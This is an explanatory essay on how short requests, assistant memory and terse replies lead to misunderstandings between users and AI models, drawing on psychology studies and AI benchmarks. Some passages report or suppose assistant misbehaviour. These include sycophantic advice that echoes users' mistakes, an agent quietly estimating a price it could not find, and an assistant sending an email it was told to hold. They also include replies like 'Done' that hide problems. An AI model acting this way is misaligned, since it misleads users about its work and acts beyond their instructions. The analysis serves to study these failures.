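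Couples may still gain something from knowing each other. The researchers picked the intended meanings for the speakers, so 14 years of marriage gave a listener little help in working them out. Savitsky and colleagues suggest that partners who work together in a narrow area, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may well communicate better there. Problems arise when they expect the same success in an area they haven't worked out together. This fits the reference games in the previous section, where people became more accurate even as they shortened their descriptions, but only for the figures they had practised on.

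The studies of couples and friends were small, with 12 and 15 sessions respectively. Lau and colleagues reproduced the general overestimation in a larger, preregistered experiment, but they didn't compare close partners with strangers. *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021), a follow-up on shared experience and group membership, gives the usual explanation for the effect of closeness. People estimate common ground by starting from their own knowledge and adjusting too little for what the other person knows.

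Shared knowledge can go out of date. The University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication bias* gives the example of someone who invites a friend to "my house" and forgets that the friend only knows the old address. In the study it describes, children aged four to six overestimated what their caregivers knew.

An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences may create a similar sense of closeness, which may lead her to write shorter requests than she should and be more confident that they worked. The grid experiment suggests that users may also misread replies. A user who reads "I left out Denver" may think of the Denver client because that client is on her mind, without considering whether the assistant's notes refer to a different Denver.

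Savitsky and colleagues studied only people, so extending their findings from spouses to assistants is an inference. Some users may treat an assistant as a tool and spell everything out. But people don't seem to need years of acquaintance to become overconfident. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a distant variety of Chinese. An assistant that writes fluently in the user's own style could also lead people to overestimate understanding, though this would need to be tested.

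### When a model judges what two people share

Language models can make a related mistake. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can distinguish what two people could both be referring to from what those people have established.

The researchers used an existing collection of 128 conversations in which one person, the giver, guides another, the follower, along a route. Each person has a map the other can't see, and the two maps differ. In one conversation, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only one. The giver says "the parked van" and means the upper one, but the follower thinks of the lower one. Earlier annotations recorded how each person understood each of 13,077 expressions. The models read the conversation and judged, for one marked expression at a time, whether both people understood it the same way at that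 point.

They did so for 72% of the expressions. In most of the remaining cases they hadn't yet settled the meaning, and in 239 each had settled on a different landmark. The following results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model Li and colleagues studied most closely, when it had the conversation from its start through the end of the current stretch of the route.

| What the model saw besides the conversation | Answered "yes, same meaning" | Correct when the meaning was shared | Correct when it was not yet settled | Correct when the two people misunderstood each other |
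|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Both maps | 73% | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| Giver's map only | 79% | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Follower's map only | 79% | 87% | 42% | 26% |

Seeing both maps raised the model's overall accuracy from 61% to 74%, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 72%. The model became better at recognising shared meanings and worse at recognising unsettled ones. With both maps, it answered "yes" almost exactly as often as it should have, so the overestimation shows in where it gave those answers and how confidently. With only one map, it clearly answered "yes" too often.

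The one-map results are probably closest to an assistant's situation, since an assistant can see its own notes but not what the user has in mind. With the follower's map alone, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only about a quarter of the misunderstandings, compared with almost half when it had no map. This suggests that adding context that covers only one side can make an AI system worse at noticing a mismatch.

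Li and colleagues also replaced the maps with written lists of landmarks or descriptions of how the maps differed, and the model still answered "yes" 68% to 72% of the time. With blank images or unrelated maps, that share fell below 20%. The information about possible landmarks therefore mattered more than the pictures. A similar bias could arise with text such as an assistant's notes, though this experiment didn't test notes.

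The model was often highly confident when it wrongly answered "yes," so its confidence did not reveal these mistakes. Seeing both maps raised its average confidence from 86% to 91%. It also answered "yes" 55% of the time for landmarks mentioned once and 79% of the time for those mentioned nine times or more. Part of this increase is reasonable, because people usually settle on a meaning after a while. But repetition doesn't guarantee that they have, and a user could write "Denver" in nine messages without ever saying which one she means.

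The bias also varied between models. Adding maps also made two other small models answer "yes" more often, but it made Qwen3-VL-4B answer "yes" less often, and Gemma-3-12B rarely answered "yes" with or without maps. All five were open models with at most 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial assistants have. They also judged other people's conversations and couldn't ask questions. The results show that models can make this mistake, but not how often an assistant makes it with its own user.

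### Requirements that users leave unsaid

A short request can also fail when every word is clear. People leave out requirements they consider obvious, and an assistant that follows the request literally may violate those requirements. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, used a simulated iPhone to test 16 models on 205 such requests.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect her colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one earbud and listen to a podcast. The phone's settings send different sound to each ear and make the right side louder. To do the job properly, the agent has to combine the two channels, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the channels change. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can find out by checking the settings.

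Other requests carry more risk. A user who tells an agent to "delete old documents to free up space" does not mean active projects or files without a backup. Someone who asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor presumably doesn't want the vendor to read internal comments about pricing.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave a model credit for a scenario only if it met every requirement. The table shows how often some of the models earned credit and the average share of requirements they met.

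| Model | Scenarios with every requirement met | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |

Even the best model left something out in more than half of the scenarios. But this rate doesn't measure how often assistants fail with ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised the scenarios to make them harder and kept only those that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, and newer models may score higher.

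Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model had met some of the requirements but not all, and found that agents often acted on the information they started with without looking for more. They turned on the main feature without checking the settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary. These findings don't show whether the models didn't notice the requirements at all or gave them too little weight. In either case, the user was wrong to expect that the agent would "obviously" take care of them.

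Systems can do better when they consider what the user wants beyond the literal request. *AURA* (2026) tested systems on 100 questions such as "where is X?", asked by someone who actually wants to know whether X is available. On a scale from 0 to 1 for covering the unstated need, literal answers scored 0.223, and a system that first inferred what the user wanted scored 0.804. A version without this separate inference step scored 0.733, so the step added only 0.071. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, both to answer the questions and to judge the answers.

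Some unstated requirements are harder to infer because nothing in the context reveals them. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) compares systems that try to find out what a user wants. Two simple systems, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, scored below 0.01 for style requirements because they rarely brought up style in free conversation. A system with a structured guide to possible requirements scored 0.55 for style, 0.64 for content and 0.74 for interaction. It still missed many requirements, and a user who thinks her preferred layout is obvious may not think to mention it.

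Most of these failures are omissions, as the first section defines them, and the tests measure how often they happen, not how often users catch them. Some would be easy to catch, since the two colleagues sharing the AirPods would probably hear that one side was too loud. But the person who forwarded the email thread would see only that the vendor had received it, as she had asked, and might not learn about the pricing comments until the vendor quoted them back to her.

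## How an assistant's memory fills the gaps in a short request

The request "Send the usual update, but leave out Denver" contains no recipients' names, addresses or text to send. A language model on its own couldn't act on it, because by default it keeps nothing from earlier sessions. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, explain that a model holds some working data during a conversation and discards it when the conversation ends. The meaning of "usual" must therefore come from notes or old chats that other software has saved and passes to the model with the request.

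### From a conversation to a note and back

The software first has to select what to keep. Users can ask an assistant to remember something, but they rarely do. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT memories of 80 users and finds that the system created 96% of them without being asked. About 84% of the entries were grounded in what the users had said. Some entries go beyond simple facts, such as one recording that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money.

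The software then condenses what it keeps. It might have reduced several pages from the manager's session in the spring to "Usual update goes to these nine people." A note like this can easily lack the date, the reason for including each person and any doubt she expressed.

When a new request arrives, the software has to choose which entries to retrieve, since passing on the whole store is usually impractical. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, describe the process with two functions. If M is the store, q the request and R the set of entries the software retrieves, then

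R = f(M, q) and answer = g(R, q)

The store affects the answer only through R. In the main experiments, the model had room for six entries from stores that averaged about 500.

Finally, the software adds the retrieved entries to the model's context, which is all the text the model can read before it answers. The context now contains both the manager's eight-word request and the old list. Unless the saved entry includes a date, the model can't tell from it that the list is months old. The manager sees her request and the reply, but she sees the retrieved list only if the product displays it.

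### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store and show

As of late 2026, the three best-known assistants all have persistent memory, but they organise it differently. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version that continually updates a broad summary of the user's situation and an older one that keeps a list of separate items. ChatGPT searches the user's history for context only when that is likely to improve the answer.

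According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics while the user is chatting. A few organisations still have an earlier version that rebuilds a summary every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data Gemini generates. Users can also save facts themselves, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as not owning a car. Google's Personal Intelligence feature also lets Gemini use content from services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube.

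| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can fill the gaps in a request | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Saved topics, project memory, past chats | Past chats, saved instructions, connected apps |
| Where users can review and correct it | Memory summary or list of saved memories | List of topics in the settings | Saved info and, for eligible users, a memory summary |
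| How to leave it out of one chat | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Switch memory off before the first message, or use an incognito chat | Switch off Personal Intelligence for that chat, where available |

These controls let users inspect what an assistant has stored, but they don't fully show what it used for a given answer. ChatGPT may list sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. ChatGPT's memory summary can also omit details. When Claude searches old chats, the user sees the search and gets links to the conversations. Claude's saved topics are less visible. On the web and in the desktop app, a crossed-out icon marks a chat with memory off, but a chat with memory on has no icon.

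Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. If the manager deleted the chat in which she first gave the list of recipients, the assistant could still use the list.

One memory entry can also affect many tasks. Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude's chat program and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, would share a memory. A user can ask Cowork to draft an update for her manager without saying who the manager is or how the manager likes updates written, because the memory already contains those details. Anthropic says that if a user corrects her company's old name in one file, every later conversation will have the right name. By the same logic, a wrong entry that nobody corrects can cause the same error in every later conversation.

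### Outdated entries and incomplete retrieval

The spring list became wrong because the manager changed it in another program. Memory also goes wrong when users do tell the assistant about a change. To study this, Uddin and colleagues simulated ten professionals who talked to an assistant over a week, a month or three months. The three-month version contained almost 2,000 sessions per person. Of the changes to what the assistant should remember, 63% were additions, 18% updates and 19% deletions.

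Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the conversations as would fit in their context windows, and six memory systems that stored and retrieved information for GPT-4o-mini. Each question required the model to recall stored information, combine several pieces of it, or recommend something that suited the person's current tastes.

Many earlier tests gave credit if the right information appeared in an answer, even if outdated information appeared beside it. The new score subtracts a penalty:

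score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required items that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all the items graders check that are outdated. Suppose the update has eight current recipients and two former ones, and the assistant lists seven of the current recipients and both former ones. P is 7/8, F is 0 and λ is 2/10, so the score is 0.875 − 0.2 = 0.675. The answer would have scored 0.875 on a test that ignored outdated names.

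The memory systems did worse as the history grew. On questions that asked for stored information, the best system scored about 72 out of 100 after a week and 41 after three months. A longer history gave the systems more information to draw on, but also more that was out of date. The penalty for outdated information took away an eighth of their points on average after a week and more than a quarter after three months.

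Uddin and colleagues then checked 75 wrong answers by hand, 25 from the best memory system for each of three kinds of question. For recommendations, 16 of the 25 errors came from outdated memories and 7 from incomplete retrieval. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction but still got a recommendation for a historical biography. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 errors in recalling information and all 25 in combining it. In one case, a project summary included the objectives and deadlines but left out the collaborators and risk assessment, which the user had added later.

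A real user would probably notice the biography, because she knows what she likes to read. She might well not notice that the risk assessment is missing, because a summary with objectives and deadlines looks finished. Incomplete retrieval, which caused two thirds of the errors in this sample, therefore tends to produce omissions. But the study didn't test whether anyone noticed the errors, and facts may change more or less often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

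Some memory software makes contradictions more likely by never replacing old entries. Behnam and Wang ran 55 conversation histories through Mem0, a widely used memory system, and it created 11,651 entries but updated or deleted none. If the manager had told such a system about her new colleague in June, it would have stored both the spring list and the June list, and could have retrieved either in response to "the usual update."

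### Why a failed retrieval is hard to notice

Behnam and Wang also counted how often the software failed to retrieve entries that a question required. It missed 61 of 113 required entries (54%) on one standard test of long-term memory, and 67% on another. Retrieving only some of the required entries helped little. On the first test, the rate of correct answers stayed near 20% until the model had all of them, then rose to 73%.

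Retrieving more entries doesn't easily solve this problem. Mem0 failed to retrieve a smaller share of the required entries, about 28%. To recover half of the missed entries, it would have had to retrieve 138 of the 291 entries in an average store, and to recover 90%, it would have had to retrieve 286.

These failures are hard to detect because an entry that the software doesn't retrieve has no effect at all. Behnam and Wang break down an entry's contribution to the answers as

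contribution = chance of retrieval × improvement when retrieved

Suppose that retrieving a note about the June change would raise the chance of a correct mailing from 30% to 90%. If the software retrieves it for one request in ten, the average chance rises by 6 percentage points. If the software never retrieves it, comparing answers with and without the note in the store would show no difference, just as it would for a useless note. A program that deletes entries with no measurable benefit could then delete the one the manager needed.

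To distinguish required entries from unneeded ones, Behnam and Wang reserved part of the model's context for randomly chosen entries. This let them compare answers to the same question with and without a given entry. Their score for telling the two kinds apart rose from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method is still far from reliable, and it requires many answers to the same question.

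A user normally gets only one answer. The manager sees the mailing that the assistant produced from the spring list, but not the one it would have produced from the June list. An outdated entry can leave a clue in the mailing, such as the name of someone who has left the company. If the software misses an entry, the manager can detect the failure only if she remembers what the entry contained, and she was relying on the assistant so that she wouldn't have to remember it.

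Developers can miss failures of this kind too. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an audit of Lita, an AI companion that stored facts, observations about its users and a narrative about itself. It wrote 839 entries, 253 of them in the fact store, which worked. In the other two stores, the software was supposed to raise an entry's confidence score as similar observations accumulated, and to flag contradictions. To recognise similar entries, it split the text at spaces and looked for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each counted as a single word and no two could match. All 586 entries in these two stores kept their initial confidence of 0.3, and the software never flagged a contradiction.

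Lita kept recalling facts, and users gave it credit for that, but they gave a middling rating to its claim to understand their interests. They would not have known from its good recall of individual facts that the other parts of the memory had failed.

### Memories that only partly apply

A memory entry can be accurate, up to date and retrieved at the right moment and still lead to a wrong answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested two language models with four memory systems. "Overreliance" in the title refers to a model's reliance on its memory, not a user's reliance on the model. They stored earlier questions with answers that were correct at the time, then asked new questions. The stored answer still applied to some of the new questions, while others shared much of their content with an earlier question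 but required a different answer.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with Mem0 on three sets of questions.

| Question set in Tang and colleagues | Accuracy when the stored answer applies, without → with memory | Accuracy when it only seems to apply, without → with memory | Right answers that memory turned wrong | Wrong answers that memory turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RippleEdits | 65% → 86% | 69% → 62% | 9.7% | 3.0% |
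| CounterLogic | 85% → 93% | 85% → 79% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CLADDER-Derived | 59% → 80% | 58% → 46% | 15.3% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all the questions where the stored answer only seemed to apply. On these questions, memory did three to six times as much harm as good. Graphiti, the memory system that helped most when the stored answer applied, also did the most harm when it didn't. This was true for both models and all three sets of questions.

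Tang and colleagues then measured how many words the new question shared with the stored case, and found that the harmful cases clustered in the middle of the range. To test whether the overlap itself caused the harm, they varied how much of a stored case the new question repeated and kept the rest the same. Memory had little influence on the answer when the overlap was small. The harm grew as the overlap increased, until the two cases were so similar that the old answer was also right for the new question.

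A user's recurring requests probably often fall into this middle range. Suppose the manager asked in March for the usual update without Denver, meaning the Denver office, which was closed that week. Her request in the Denver exchange is nearly identical and differs only in what she means by "Denver." To the assistant, the March case would look like an excellent match. This is an inference, because Tang and colleagues tested questions with definite answers, not requests from people who assumed a shared history.

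They also propose a remedy called MemTrim, which divides each memory into separate facts and compares them with the new question. If the question contradicts a fact that the old answer depended on, MemTrim removes the fact and the old answer before the model sees them. Tang and colleagues report that this reduced the errors while preserving most of the benefit. But MemTrim relies on the question to supply the conflicting fact, and shorter requests give it less to compare. A message containing only "Denver", for example, doesn't contradict a note about the Denver office, so MemTrim would presumably keep the note.

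Memory can also turn a remark about one situation into a general rule. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated user talked to an assistant about something ordinary, such as organising a garage, and made a passing remark about anxiety, numbers or forms. The assistant wrote its own notes and later answered an unrelated question. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned the remark's subject, compared with at most 5% for the same chat without the remark.

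The effect on the answers was less consistent. DeepSeek's model left out 8 percentage points more of the decision-critical information with the remark than without it. The difference was 4 points and borderline statistically significant for Claude Haiku, and not significant for the other three models. Gemini left out more after any earlier chat. It omitted 16% of the information with no earlier chat and 27% after one without the remark. So an assistant's notes can make its answers less complete, but the stored trait clearly caused this in only one of the five models.

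Users have noticed assistants bringing up memories that didn't fit the current situation. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One user asked for an iced drink on a hot day and got a reminder to avoid cold things. Another deliberately started a new conversation to keep an old personal issue out of a new task. The interviews don't show how common such cases are. Unwanted reminders are also easier to notice than facts an assistant leaves out because of a stored preference, since the reminders appear in the answer.

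### Instructions lost in a long session

Memory can fail within a single session too. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a session exceeds that limit, the software must drop or summarise some of the earlier text. When Uddin and colleagues gave models long histories without a memory system, the models repeated less outdated information over longer periods. This happened only because much of the history no longer fitted in the context window, so relevant information was missing too.

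Summarizing earlier messages preserves more than deleting them, but it can still lose an instruction. Suppose the manager begins a long session with "don't email anyone until I've checked the text," and then spends two hours revising the update with the assistant. A summary of the session might describe the update in detail but omit the instruction, which is only one line long and has had no effect so far. If she then writes "looks good, now the Denver version," the assistant might prepare that version and send it without waiting for her to check it, because the instruction she is still relying on is no longer in its context.

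Repeated summarising makes such a loss more likely. If each summary had a hypothetical 95% chance of preserving a given instruction, the instruction would survive five summaries only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Software that stores instructions separately might do better. Users write ChatGPT's custom instructions directly, for example, so these don't depend on a summary of the conversation. The risk is greatest for prohibitions. The manager would probably notice at once if the assistant lost an instruction to use a table, but she wouldn't see that it had lost an instruction not to send an email until it sent one.

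### What users think the assistant remembers

How much users leave out of a request depends on what they believe the assistant remembers. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. The users described its memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional compared with human memory. But most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT had remembered about them. They wanted to see more of what it stored and have more control over it.

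These users seem to have misjudged ChatGPT's memory. They thought it remembered in detail and never forgot, although OpenAI says that it doesn't retain every detail of every conversation. They also didn't expect some of what it had kept. The first mistake could lead a user to write "the usual update" when the assistant has only part of the information. The second could leave her unaware of a note that changes how the assistant interprets "Denver." Chen and colleagues focused on privacy and didn't examine whether their participants wrote shorter requests or caught fewer errors, so this connection is an inference.

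*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who expected the model to remember earlier sessions when it couldn't. One asked it to repeat a message from an earlier conversation, and the model replied that it retained nothing between interactions. Another insisted they had already provided a script.

In such cases, an assistant with no memory has an advantage over one with an incomplete memory. It will often say that it lacks the material or ask for it, while an assistant with an incomplete memory may find something that looks close enough. If the manager's assistant had kept no list, it would probably have had to ask her for the recipients, and the new colleague would have received the update.

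### When users' own mistakes come back as advice

The notes in an assistant's memory come largely from what the user has said, including any mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how such mistakes affect advice within a single conversation. For each of four imaginary survival situations, sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by usefulness on their own, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the items at the top.

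Users' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that experts said didn't belong. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice. When the advice repeated all of a user's wrong items, its score was an estimated 0.39 lower than when it repeated none, and the user's final ranking scored about 0.09 lower. Users with more errors to correct therefore tended to get worse advice.

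Koyuturk and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to reuse what the user has written, but they didn't randomly assign the mistakes. GPT-4o may overrate the same items that people do, so it could have recommended some of the wrong items without seeing the user's ranking. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to ask GPT-4o for advice on the same situations without the users' rankings, or with rankings they had altered.

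Training helped only a little. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. One group then got general advice on writing prompts, and the other learned specific techniques, such as leaving personal assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism. The specific techniques didn't significantly reduce how often GPT-4o repeated wrong items, but they made it much less likely to rank those items where the user had.

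Something similar could happen across sessions, although the experiment did not test persistent memory or a newer model. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse a user's words just because they are in its context, even without a tendency to please. A retrieved note also puts the user's words, or a paraphrase of them, into the context. The effect might be weaker across sessions, since the software may not save or retrieve a particular mistake, whereas an earlier message in a short conversation is always in the context.

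A mistake that does return after several months may be harder to recognise, though. In the survival tasks, people read the advice only minutes after making their own ranking. Suppose the manager once wrote "I think the Denver client only wants the quarterly report," and the assistant dropped the "I think" and stored this as "Denver client receives quarterly report only." If she later asks who should get the monthly update and the assistant leaves out the client, she may not remember that the information came from her, and may take the omission as independent confirmation of what she already believed.

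## Why readers miss errors and omissions in short replies

A reader can notice an error in a reply only if the reply contradicts itself or something she already knows. "Done" is too short to contradict itself, and it fits whatever the manager believes about the mailing. A longer reply is easier to check only if it includes details that would reveal a mistake in the work.

### How redundancy exposes errors

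Engineers face a similar problem when they send data over an unreliable line. Suppose a machine can send four messages, encoded as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If one digit flips on the way, the receiver gets a different valid message and can't detect the error. Now suppose the machine adds a third digit so that the number of ones is always even, which makes the messages 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any single flip then produces an invalid message, such as 111, so the receiver can detect the error. Two flips would still turn one valid message into another.

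A receiver can detect any combination of up to d − 1 errors, where d, the minimum distance, is the smallest number of places in which any two valid messages differ. The two-digit code has d = 1, so even one wrong digit may go undetected. The three-digit code has d = 2, so the receiver can detect any error in one digit. In a fully compressed code, every possible string is a valid message, so d is 1 and the receiver can't detect any error from the string alone.

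Redundancy in ordinary sentences can also help readers detect errors. Suppose an assistant writes that a meeting has moved to "Thursday 12 March 2026." The weekday is redundant because it follows from the date. If a random error changes the date but not the weekday, the two will disagree in about six cases out of seven, and a reader with a calendar can notice the mismatch. If the assistant writes only "moved to the 12th," the reader can't detect such an error from the message alone, because "the 13th" would look equally plausible.

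Including the weekday still doesn't guarantee that an error can be detected. "Thursday 19 March 2026" is also a real date and differs only in the day number, so d is still 1. The weekday doesn't expose a date that is wrong by whole weeks, which is an easy mistake to make with a recurring meeting. Adding "the second Thursday of the month" would expose a date that is off by one week. It wouldn't expose a wrong month in this case, because February 2026 had exactly four weeks and 12 February was also a second Thursday.

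Redundancy also helps only if the parts can go wrong separately. An assistant that looks up the wrong meeting will probably write the correct weekday for the wrong date, so the two will match. Similarly, writing "Denver" three times would protect the word against typing errors but wouldn't show which Denver the writer meant.

Abbaschian borrows a measure of what a message leaves open from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If X is what the sender transmitted and Y is what the receiver got, the equivocation is

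H(X | Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x | y)

Equivocation measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver still is about X after receiving Y. In the Denver exchange, X is what the assistant did and Y is its reply. Suppose the manager, if she thought about it, would put the chance that the assistant left out the client at 70% and the chance that it left out the office at 30%, which is an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. The assistant replies "Done" in both cases, so the equivocation is still 0.88 bits after she reads it. "Done, without the Denver office" would reduce it to zero.

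"Done, without Denver" is longer than "Done" but leaves the same 0.88 bits of uncertainty if the assistant would have written it in both cases. The manager wouldn't feel this uncertainty, because she would take "Denver" to mean the client. Abbaschian points out that one can't detect such a mismatch with Shannon's theory alone. The theory assumes fixed decoding rules that both sides know, but two people can give the same words different meanings.

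### Errors that readers know enough to catch

Readers also miss errors that conflict with something they know. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson described what became known as the Moses illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two," even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

Erickson and Mattson checked that their participants knew the relevant facts. In their first experiment, which showed questions on a computer, people missed the wrong name about 52% of the time, but that rate is imprecise because only four questions contained a wrong name. In a later experiment with printed booklets, the rate was about 36%.

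A related example is a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. According to *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accept the question as valid, even though they know Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician.

The wrong name has to fit fairly well, and the illusion disappears if the question is about Nixon's animals. *The Moses illusion* favours an explanation by Park and Reder (2003), in which readers first check quickly for a rough match between the sentence and what they know, and inspect it carefully only if they find a mismatch. Moses passes the first check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water. Hsu and Kaiser, in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, note that researchers often attribute the illusion to top-down processing, in which readers build meaning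 more from what they expect than from the words in front of them.

If this explanation is right, the errors an assistant is most likely to make are also hard to notice. An assistant that confuses two things usually confuses similar ones, such as two recipient lists or two Denvers. The manager would probably notice if a reply said the update had gone to the company's landlord. She could easily read past "sent to the spring list," even though she knows she has changed the list since then. This is an inference, since the experiments tested general knowledge, not replies about the reader's own work.

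### How wording directs attention

A sentence can also draw attention away from the part that is wrong. The Moses question asks for a number and takes for granted that Moses took the animals. Linguists use the word "focus" for the part that a sentence presents as its main point. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt and colleagues (2004) had people read a short passage twice and say whether a word had changed. Some changes were small in meaning, such as "cider" to "beer," and others were large. People missed more of the small changes when the sentence's structure put the focus elsewhere. Readers still register a word outside the focus, but they seem to keep only a rough idea of what it meant.

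Presupposed content is often outside the focus. Compare two replies that the manager could have received:

- "I sent the update to the usual list at 9:15."
- "The list I used for the update was the one from April."

The first reply presents the time as new information and the existence of one usual list as already known. Even the denial, "I didn't send the update to the usual list," implies that there is such a list. To object, the manager would have to interrupt the discussion and ask which list the assistant considers usual. The second reply makes the list the main point, so a reader who remembers her change in June has a reason to pause at "April."

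The evidence that readers scrutinise presupposed content less than asserted content is weaker than the evidence for the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson also had people judge statement versions of their questions as true or false. When the statements were presented in booklets, people missed about 27% of the errors, compared with 36% for questions. This fits the idea that readers scrutinise a claim more when they have to judge it. But the figures come from separate experiments, and people who are asked whether a sentence is true are already looking for falsehoods. Erickson and Mattson concluded that focus wasn't the root of the illusion, since it also occurred with statements.

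Emphasising a name might lead readers to object to correct names as well as wrong ones. An experiment on assistants' replies would therefore have to count false alarms as well as detected errors. It could, for example, present the same correct and incorrect lists both as "the usual list" and as the main point of the sentence.

### Why missing information is harder to notice

A reader can catch the wrong name in the Moses question by looking carefully at every word, but she can't catch an omission that way, because every word in the reply may be correct. If a reply makes four statements, she can check each one, but there is no limit to what it could have left out.

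Omission neglect is people's tendency to give too little weight to what they haven't been told. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a scenario about whether two schools should merge. Some received all of the information and others only about half, but both groups considered their information about equally adequate and felt about equally competent to decide. The decisions of people given half depended heavily on which half they had read.

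This result makes it doubtful that a user will sense that something is missing from an incomplete reply. But the participants in the experiment knew nothing about the schools beforehand, while the manager knows her clients and may notice that a name is missing. Her knowledge helps most with things she would have put in the reply herself, and least with things that only the assistant came across, such as a bounced email or a file it couldn't open.

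In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed the estimate, and none of the three arrived at the correct answer.

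The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The study was small, and the users were handling several tasks at once. They could have checked the agent's full list of steps and screenshots for what the final answer left out, but several complained that this record was long and repetitive. Giving readers more text is therefore not enough if they have to search it for an omission they don't know about.

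Some users notice an omission and accept it. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. This isn't an undetected error under the definition in the first section.

In a follow-up study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people, most of whom had taken part before, three kinds of summary of finished tasks. Half wanted more help understanding when and why the agent hadn't found something. One preferred a summary that listed requirements because it showed "what it seemed to be unable to find." She thought the other two kinds gave an impression of confidence that wasn't justified.

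### When silence counts as evidence

Readers overlook what a reply leaves out and also draw conclusions from the omission. If some of the manager's emails had bounced, she would expect to hear about it, so she takes "Done" to mean that none did. Grice's maxim of Quantity supports this reading.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of argument from silence in *Relying on Others* (2010), using the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now." Such a belief is reasonable only if some source would have discovered the fact and passed it on, enough time has gone by, and the news would have reached the person relying on the silence. People often have good grounds for it. For example, someone who has heard nothing about an earthquake in her own city today can safely conclude that there wasn't a large one.

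How much silence proves can be calculated. Let p be the chance that a problem occurred before the reader sees the reply, and r the chance that the assistant would have reported such a problem. If the assistant never reports problems that didn't occur, the chance of a problem after a reply that mentions none is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The following table uses a hypothetical 20% for p.

| Chance that the assistant would report a problem, r | Chance of a problem after a silent reply |
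|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 19.2% |

If an assistant reports nearly every problem, a reader can take its silence as good evidence that nothing went wrong, but if it hardly ever reports one, she learns almost nothing from its silence. She may therefore reason correctly but misjudge r, the chance that the assistant would report a problem. A colleague who sends out a mailing and gets bounced emails will nearly always mention them. If a manager expects the same of an assistant that reports only whether it finished, she will read far too much into "Done."

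A user can make this worse by telling an assistant to keep its replies short, which gives it a reason to leave out minor problems and so lowers r. She may still interpret its silence as she did before. Persistent memory could carry her instruction into later sessions, when she might have forgotten giving it.

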